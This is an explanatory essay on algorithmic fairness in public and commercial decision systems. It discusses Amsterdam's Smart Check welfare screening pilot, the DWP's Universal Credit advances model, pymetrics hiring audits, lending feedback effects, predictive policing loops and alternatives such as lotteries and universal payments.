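A constraint on group totals doesn't determine who within a group gets the places. Suppose half of B's members live near a hospital and have costs of 100 times their need, while the other half live far away and have costs of 80 times their need, so that B's costs average 90 times need. The programme sets aside 50 places for B and fills them by recorded cost, which puts the cut-off at $8,000. People in the nearby half exceed it if their need is above 80, but nobody in the distant half does, so all 50 places go to people who live near a hospital. A and B get the same number of places, but the people in B whose records understate their need most get none.

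Baumann likewise identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. To find such cases, a designer has to compare outcomes within each group, ideally using an independent measure of need. This is difficult because the number of subgroups grows quickly as characteristics are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so a test on 1,000 people has an average of 25 in each. In a subgroup of that size, one person's result changes the rate by four percentage points.

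### Constraints that fail on new data

A flexible model can memorise its training records. It then makes no mistakes on those records for either group, so both error rates are zero and the fairness constraint has nothing to correct. The mistakes appear only when the model is used on new people. Delaney and colleagues trained three kinds of model with the reductions method and a standard toolkit's default settings, requiring equal true positive rates. They compared the results with those from setting thresholds on *validation data*, records kept out of training.

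| Model and data | Gap in training | Gap on new data | Gap on new data, thresholds set on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Random forest, census incomes | 0% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Boosted trees, heart attack patients | 0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |

Accuracy on new data was the same for the first two models, and two percentage points lower for the third with the validation method. Careful tuning can also prevent memorisation, but a perfect training score should make a designer suspicious.

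Small groups make fairness estimates uncertain, even with validation data. If the data include only 50 sick people from group B and the model finds 45 of them, the estimated true positive rate is 90%, with a standard error of about four points. That sample is too small to confirm that B's rate is within two points of A's. In Delaney and colleagues' tests on abusive online messages, a shortage of positive examples made the estimated gaps unstable. Giving the toolkit people's recorded groups instead of estimated ones didn't reliably improve the results.

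## Testing the system on real cases

Validation data are records from before the model was in use, so they can't show what happens when new people apply and staff start to act on its advice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector systems behave in real use. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Amsterdam. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, tested it in stages and then abandoned it. The city also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data.

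### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to do the caseworker's first check, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

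The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, found that more than half of these files were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The model had therefore learned from people already under suspicion. The city admitted that the labels were also partly a matter of opinion.

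Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. It persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still called for the project to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate, but the city continued with the project.

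### Two sides of the first model's results

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model. A wrong flag means that the model selected an application that did not need investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
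| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people who did not need investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group who did not need investigating. This is 53% (13.70/25.86) for Dutch applicants and 40% (17.68/43.88) for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%.

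Non-Dutch applicants could complain that the model flagged 44% of those with nothing wrong in their files, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants could answer that a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. As in the dispute over COMPAS, both would be right. The same figures imply that the model found 59% of the non-Dutch files that needed investigating but only 44% of the Dutch ones.

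These base rates depend on the judgement of city staff. If staff judged foreigners' files more harshly, the 60% rate is too high, and some of the flags counted as correct were wrong.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an organisation has to check only the people it flags, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it did not flag had nothing wrong.

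The drawback appears when base rates differ. Suppose the city had reduced wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.70% of the group, the same share as for Dutch applicants. The model would then have met the city's definition of fairness. But only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their false positive rate would still have been 34%. Those applicants would have remained about 1.3 times as likely as their Dutch counterparts to face a needless investigation.

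### A trial without consequences

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

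Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

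Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew after reweighting, including the difference in false discovery rates. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by migration background might leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, no better off.

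Reweighting can also close a gap partly by making the model worse for the group it had served better. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,000 sets of health records in which 7–14% of people had an illness or other event. When a minority group had the higher rate, reweighting made the model miss a larger share of that group's cases. The increase was six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, and it accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

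The harm in welfare screening is a wrong flag, rather than a missed case as in health care. The equivalent danger in Amsterdam was that reweighting would equalise wrong flags across groups partly by wrongly flagging more Western applicants.

### The 2023 pilot

The city next used the reweighted model to score nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, dates the pilot to April–July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.

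The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main task. The number of investigations rose, and the model's flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags had been.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register lists Smart Check as no longer in use, but its entry still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, which is what the city believed before the pilot.

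### What is known about the causes, and what is guesswork

The excess flags probably arose because files that needed investigating were more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. If the scores were accurate for the training files, about 56 in 100 of those with a score of 0.56 would need investigating. Suppose that half of all the training files needed it, but only 7% of ordinary applications do. Among ordinary applications, problem files would then be 0.14 times as common as in training (7% instead of 50%), and clean files 1.86 times as common (93% instead of 50%). The 56 problem files would shrink to about 8 and the 44 clean ones would grow to about 82, so a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that the application needs investigating.

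Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes from the pattern of errors that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. On the assumptions above, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem. It is less clear why the earlier trial, which also used recent applications, had not given a warning.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected, which would fit the results for nationality. But the city did not reweight by sex, so overcorrection could explain the results for women only indirectly, for example if men and women differed in nationality. The people applying in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier records.

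The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, a relative gap at least as large would occur by chance only about one time in thirty.

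The journalists' evidence also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests itself and gave the journalists totals. It could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data, or its published results for the reweighted model, although the new results were similar.

### Testing before anyone is affected

Smart Check's first stage of testing used only old files, so it put no applicant at risk. Some governments have skipped even this step. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes.

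Rotterdam also told the journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The consulting firm Accenture had built the model, which used 315 variables and was trained on known fraud cases, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes recount in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025). The variables included neighbourhood, enrolment in a language course and several details about motherhood and past partners.

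Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's training data, code and model file, and used them to score realistic profiles. A foreign mother with money problems was among the highest-risk profiles, and the score rose if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The city could have run this test before it began using the model in 2018. The test shows what raises a score, but not whether people with high scores had broken the rules. To find that out, an organisation needs the outcomes of investigations, preferably of people it chose at random.

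### Hiring tools that pass their audits

A test before use can also miss a problem if it averages results across different jobs. Suppose an employer gets 100 Black and 100 White applicants for a warehouse job and the same numbers for a finance job. Its software recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. Overall, it recommends 60% of each group, but in finance the Black selection rate is two-thirds of the White rate, which fails the four-fifths rule.

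Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications processed by pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An audit of these totals would have passed the system, and the company's own earlier study had found no cause for concern.

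The researchers then examined each job separately, as US guidelines require. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of the 772 jobs with enough data. When a study tests hundreds of jobs, some gaps will look significant by chance, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 10.6%. These jobs tended to have many Black applicants, receiving about 26% of all applications from Black people. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that about 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the software had recommended the disadvantaged groups at the same rate as the most favoured one.

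Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had constraints against adverse impact. Like Smart Check, these models looked fairer in development than with real applicants. One possible reason is that pymetrics trained each model to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in its database, and job applicants may resemble neither group.

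Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict performance at work. Their results therefore show which jobs need a closer look, but do not establish that any employer broke the law.

Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. An audit of one employer would miss this. The screening company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one employer, so one poor result can hurt a person's applications to several employers.

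### A control group in the British benefits system

The live test run by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is better designed than Amsterdam's pilot, though its criterion for fairness is weak. The DWP's model looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of the country's main low-income benefit. Staff receive the requests that the model scores as high risk, mixed with a random control sample that includes some scored as low risk. They don't see the scores or know which requests the model selected, so its ratings can't influence their decisions.

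In 2024–25, staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in the model's referrals as in the random control sample, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The sample also includes requests that the model rated low-risk, so it reveals fraud that the model missed. Smart Check's pilot had no such comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening. The Pulitzer Center article says instead that a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

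To test for bias, DWP compares how often the model refers requests from each group and how often staff then reject the referred requests. It counts a rejection as a correct referral. It considers the result good if a group is above the comparison group on both measures or below it on both. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often members of each group face a wrong referral, assuming that half of the comparison group's referrals are correct, which is an invented figure.

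| Group and comparison | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is correct | DWP's verdict | Relative chance of a wrong referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent | 2.3 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent | 4.0 |
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent | 1.3 |
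| Couples, compared with single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent | 1.5 |
| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent | 0.5 |

Couples pass DWP's test because both of their figures are below 1. The test ignores how far the figures are from 1. A referral of a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. If more than about a fifth of single people's referrals are correct, couples therefore face more wrong referrals, even though the model refers them less often.

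DWP assured the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, that the model does not use nationality. Yet the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. By Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, non-UK nationals would be at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred, whatever share of UK nationals' referrals is correct.

DWP decided to retrain the model because of the results for nationality and some age groups, but to keep using it meanwhile. It argues that a person makes every decision and that a referral typically delays a legitimate payment by only one day. That delay is a much smaller burden than a home visit in Amsterdam. The savings are also small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected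 requests.

DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. An earlier internal analysis had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing another model, which helps choose existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. Staff still make all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews can find underpayments as well as overpayments, so a fair test should count the underpayments that the model finds or misses.

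A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models referred for investigation, and what the results were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave no figures by group. The answer may be correct, because a case review is officially a check on accuracy rather than a fraud investigation, but a claimant still has to go through the review.

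### Deciding in advance when to stop

Amsterdam's team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct its bias, but they disagreed about what the pilot's results meant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

A written rule could have settled part of this before the pilot began. For example, the rule could have been to end the pilot if the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, or if its flags were not clearly more accurate. Smart Check would have failed both tests, so ending the pilot would not have required any argument about bias.

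A rule about bias also has to specify what must be proved, and by whom. Small pilots rarely produce enough data to prove either equal treatment or discrimination, so almost any small pilot will fail if the city requires proof that the model treats groups equally, and pass if it requires proof of discrimination. The rule should also name the groups to be compared, because each extra test gives a fair model another chance to fail by accident. Lighthouse Reports compared results across eight characteristics. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair model would have about a one in three chance of failing at least one.

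The pilot's size should depend on the smallest gap the city wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongly flagging 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would need about 3,200 people of each sex, four times as many as Smart Check's pilot covered. At that pilot's pace, this would take about a year. If the gap were real, the larger pilot would also put about 70 more women through needless investigations than if the model wrongly flagged women at the same rate as men.

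## Deciding whether to deploy

Smart Check's pilot lasted about three months. Many effects take longer to appear, because a system's decisions change people's circumstances and the records that later decisions rely on. Before deploying a system, an organisation has to estimate these delayed effects and consider whether to rank people at all. It could instead apply a simple rule, hold a lottery or pay for more places.

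### How lending changes credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a loan does to the borrower. In their main example, repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The lender has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it loses money on anyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. People with a chance between two-thirds and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but a lender that maximises profit turns them down.

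When a fairness constraint makes a lender accept more people from a disadvantaged group, the lender first adds applicants whom a loan will probably help. If it has to accept still more, it adds people whom a loan will probably hurt. The table shows an invented group divided equally among five chances of repayment: 90%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 30%. Refused applicants keep their old score.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Lowest repayment chance accepted | Average change in the group's scores |
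|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 55% | +6.8 |
| 80% | 40% | −5.3 |

Lending to 40% of the group gives it a larger gain than the profit-maximising rule does. Lending to about 46% gives it the same gain on average as that rule, and lending to 60% gives it a smaller one. At 80%, the group's scores fall.

Under statistical parity, the acceptance rate depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. A lender that must accept both groups at the same rate will stay close to the most profitable rate for the larger group, because moving away from that rate costs more than moving away from the smaller group's. If that rate is 80% and the disadvantaged group is small, parity pushes the disadvantaged group towards the bottom row. Equal true positive rates often require a smaller increase, but can also reduce lending. If a disadvantaged group consists mostly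 of very safe and very risky applicants, the lender may already accept a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's, and would have to refuse some of them to equalise the rates.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, statistical parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while requiring equal true positive rates had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was so cautious that neither criterion lowered their average score.

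These results assume that the lender knows how likely people are to repay. If its records understate the disadvantaged group's likelihood of repaying, it already lends them too little, and fairness constraints help in more cases. A credit score is only a proxy for a borrower's welfare, and the model leaves out what happens to people who are refused and turn to a more expensive lender.

Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct objective of maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, a lender that could afford the lost profit would then lend to 40% of the group. This is difficult because the lender would have to predict how a loan affects the borrower as well as whether the borrower repays.

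### What later research adds

Researchers have since extended the model to many rounds of decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reviews studies in which a group is harmed even though the decision-maker enforces fairness in every round. In some of them, people stop applying if the system is inaccurate for their group or accepts too few of its members. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes how parity can also give firms less reason to invest in accurate models, which can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

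But a fairer rule doesn't always cost the lender money in the long run, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, using a version of the same lending model. A lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default breaks even at a repayment chance of 83%. Lending to an applicant with an 82% chance costs it 0.08 on average. If she repays and comes back with a 90% chance of repaying again, the lender can expect to earn 0.4 on her next loan. If she defaults, it can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. The expected later gain is therefore 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33, which is more than the initial expected loss of 0.08.

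On the credit-score data, the most profitable cut-off for Black applicants before lending began was about 655. Once loans had changed people's scores, the lender would have done better with a cut-off of about 580. The cut-off for White applicants stayed the same, so it hardly affected this result. However, the comparison leaves out what the lender loses on the first round of extra loans. That loss is tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but may not be for those 75 points below it.

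The result also depends on the definition of fairness. It holds most easily when fairness means improving the acceptance rate of the worse-off group. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead required a small gap between groups, the lender refused more White applicants, and its losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants.

Their last experiment shows that accuracy can be a misleading way to monitor a system. They assumed that defaulting lowers a score but repaying doesn't raise it. As the lender accepted riskier Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores dropped. This made it easier for the lender to identify people who wouldn't repay, so its accuracy improved while the applicants' prospects got worse.

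Designers can try to catch such effects in advance. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a system and its surroundings over time to find which settings affect long-run fairness most. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that lets the user cap the probability of returning a model with unfair delayed effects. Both approaches need a good account of how decisions affect people, and *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that people may change their behaviour in response to the policy.

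### Patrols and police records

Feedback can also distort the records without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the police send one patrol to the district with more records, and a patrol records one crime wherever it goes. After 100 days the count is 160 to 40, although the districts still have equal crime.

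Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule that picks a district at random in proportion to its records. If the records are split 60–40, about 60 of the next 100 patrols go to the first district and 40 to the second, so the new records have the same split. Chance may shift the split a little, but more data doesn't move it towards 50–50.

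If crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other. But this can take a very long time. If both districts started with 50 records, the district with the 11% chance would have 90% of the records only after roughly a trillion crimes.

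Larger differences matter much sooner. The researchers simulated patrols in the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, letting old records gradually expire. Estimates of drug use implied that 57% of patrols should go to the first district, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

Their correction is to keep each new record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. In the 60–40 example, the police would keep 40% of 60 records from the first district and 60% of 40 from the second, which is 24 from each. Residents can report crimes wherever the patrols are, which reduces the distortion but, in the model, doesn't remove it. The correction assumes that patrols record crime, and residents report it, in proportion to its true rate. If people in one district distrust the police and report less, the corrected figures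 will still be wrong.

There is less evidence of runaway feedback in real police forces. In a 2018 analysis of a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the software. Because the analysts also worked from past records, the trial couldn't detect a distortion that both methods shared.

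### When the objective itself does harm

Correcting a system's feedback doesn't help much if it optimises for the wrong goal. Overdorf and colleagues argue that operators often have little reason to pursue a fair goal. The problem they see in spreading sub-prime loans evenly also arises with wages. If Uber matches drivers with riders in a way that keeps wages low, as they say it does, equalising earnings between ethnic groups only spreads the low wages evenly.

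An operator can also leave people out of its objective. The navigation app Waze might give all its users equally good routes while sending heavy traffic down streets whose residents don't use it. Some residents have responded by reporting closures and traffic jams on their own streets. Overdorf and colleagues want to develop more such defences, which don't rely on the operator's goodwill. These defences are a poor substitute for regulation, because the traffic may move to a street whose residents are less organised.

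Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe object in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) that the usual fairness criteria permit inequality as long as merit explains it. Suppose two workers produce £80 and £20 worth of goods a day, and an employer who can't tell them apart pays each £50. If an algorithm predicted their productivity perfectly, the employer could pay them £80 and £20. The algorithm would satisfy most fairness criteria, but the gap in pay would grow from nothing to £60. Kasy and Abebe would assess an algorithm by its effect on inequality, and also ask who chooses its objective.

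In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green proposes changing what a decision does to people. A false positive is very serious if a higher COMPAS score means a month in jail. If a higher score means a free ride to court instead, the mistakes do little damage, even though the error rates are the same.

This is a strong argument for reform, but a lender can't reform the school system, and its applicants need a decision this year. A fairness criterion may still improve that decision. However, passing a fairness test can make a bad policy look acceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, therefore want auditors to establish who chose the objective and what would happen without automation. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objective before deployment, and a practical way to challenge decisions afterwards.

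### Whether to predict people's futures

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for making decisions about people by predicting their futures. They argue that common flaws undermine developers' claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids those flaws.

A correct prediction may not help anyone choose what to do. A school might know which pupils will drop out, but if they are leaving to earn money, extra maths lessons won't keep them. Proper appeals also use up some of the money that automation was supposed to save.

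People's lives are also hard to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how children from about 4,000 families would be doing at 15, using thousands of facts about each family. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades, and were not much better than a simple formula with four variables.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every system. England's health funding formula divides money between areas, and the British benefits model looks for fraud in requests that people have already made. Even for predictions about individuals, a modest improvement on guesswork can be useful if the decision is to offer help. The default is more convincing for decisions that punish people or take something away. For any of these systems, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven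 Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) recommends that, before they start building, organisations settle whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable.

### Human decisions as the comparison

An organisation that rejects a system still has to make the decisions some other way, and people can be biased too. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) cites a study of American mortgages. At traditional lenders, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than similar borrowers. At online lenders, which rely more on algorithms, they paid 0.053 points more. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 a year at a traditional lender and $159 at an online one, a gap about a third smaller.

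The best-known evidence against human judgement comes from bail decisions in New York City. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the records of people arrested between 2008 and 2013. It predicted who would miss a court hearing, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest.

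In simulations, using the model's ranking reduced missed hearings by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed hearings. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. These outcomes could improve together because the judges' decisions were well short of the Pareto frontier.

Real judges don't have to follow a model. From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider risk scores, but Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. There are also cheaper ways to get people to court, such as text reminders, which require neither a risk score nor detention. Alissa Fishbane and colleagues reported in 2020 that reminders in New York City reduced missed hearings by 21%, though the recipients had summonses for minor offences,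 so the figure isn't directly comparable with the bail study's 25%.

Defenders of algorithms also say that a written objective is easier to challenge than an official's unspoken one. Researchers found the flaw in the care management software because they could see what it predicted, and Boston parents saw a new school timetable before it took effect and rejected it. A tester can run thousands of altered files through a model, which would be impractical with a caseworker. This advantage disappears if the operator keeps the system secret, as the IRS does with its audit selection. A mistake in one model can also affect everyone it scores, whereas different caseworkers make different mistakes.

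### More places or a better ranking

An organisation with money to spend can improve its model or help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these two options. The table applies the paper's formula to a programme meant to reach the 200 worst-off people in a population of 1,000. The formula assumes that people's outcomes and the model's errors both follow a bell curve.

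| Places | Variation the model explains | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 87 |
| 200 | 45% | 109 |
| 275 | 25% | 109 |
| 400 | 25% | 138 |

Adding 75 places helps as many of the worst-off as a very large improvement in the model. If each place costs $1,000, the programme should choose the better model only if it costs less than $75,000 for each round of places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that adding places for another 1% of the population usually achieves more than explaining another 1% of the variation, except when the model explains almost nothing or almost everything. They found a similar pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Their measure assumes that selecting the wrong person does no harm, which is reasonable for job training but not for fraud investigations.

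The answer can also depend on the welfare function. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a programme in Ethiopia that pays poor households $100 a year and spends $13 on each survey to find out who is poor. The typical programme it starts from has survey data on 20% of households and pays 5% of households. If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme was already dividing its money well between surveys and payments.

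The researchers then switched to a function that favours the very poorest, equivalent to an α of 3. Under this function, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household that consumes half as much as another. The programme should then have moved money from payments to surveys, because distinguishing the poorest households from other poor households mattered more.

The same researchers found that, for German jobseekers, a person's history with the employment agency provided nearly all the useful information. A simple rule based on past unemployment might therefore work almost as well as a full model, and jobseekers could check it themselves.

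### Lotteries among eligible people

A lottery makes small differences in a score matter less. In the example of groups A and B, the health programme could set a minimum recorded cost and fill its 100 places at random from everyone above it.

| Method | Places to A–B, on average | Total need of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by recorded cost | 74–26 | 9,385 |
| Lottery above $8,000 | 64–36 | 9,160 |
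| Lottery above $5,000 | 53–47 | 7,630 |
| Lottery among everyone | 50–50 | 5,000 |

The $8,000 lottery removes about two-fifths of the gap and lowers the total need of the people selected by only 2.4%. With a lower threshold, the lottery gives many places to people who need them much less. A lottery is most attractive when the programme can tell who has a serious need but can't reliably rank those people.

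Lotteries also provide evidence about whether a programme works. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more people in its public health insurance and nearly 90,000 on the waiting list, so it drew names. Researchers compared winners with losers and found that insurance increased the use of health care and reduced depression and financial strain. Ranking the applicants would have made that comparison much harder, because the people selected would have differed from the others to begin with.

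### South Africa's automated income check

A fixed rule doesn't predict people's futures, but it can still rely on a bad proxy. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It paid 370 rand a month, or about $23, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Regulations issued in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the result of an automated check final. The check searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income.

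One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, so a short-term loan or money held for a relative could count as income. Unsuccessful applicants could appeal only online. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, because the regulations changed several parts of the process at once.

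The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set a hearing for 25 August 2026.

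Comparing refusal rates between groups might not have exposed the problem, because the deposit test could wrongly exclude poor people in every group. The agency could have found these errors by interviewing a random sample of refused applicants about where the deposits came from.

### Paying everyone

Universal provision removes the need to test anyone's income. In the Ethiopian example, paying $100 to each of the country's 27.3 million households would cost about $2.7 billion a year. With the same budget, the state could instead survey every household for about $355 million and spend the rest on the poorest third. If the surveys identified that third perfectly, each of those 9 million households would receive about $264.

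Real surveys contain errors, and if these excluded a third of the poor households, 3 million would get nothing instead of $100. A government with an effective tax system can recover much of a universal payment from richer people, which weakens the case for testing incomes first. Where few people pay income tax, the government has to choose between giving the poorest households more on average and making sure none is left out.
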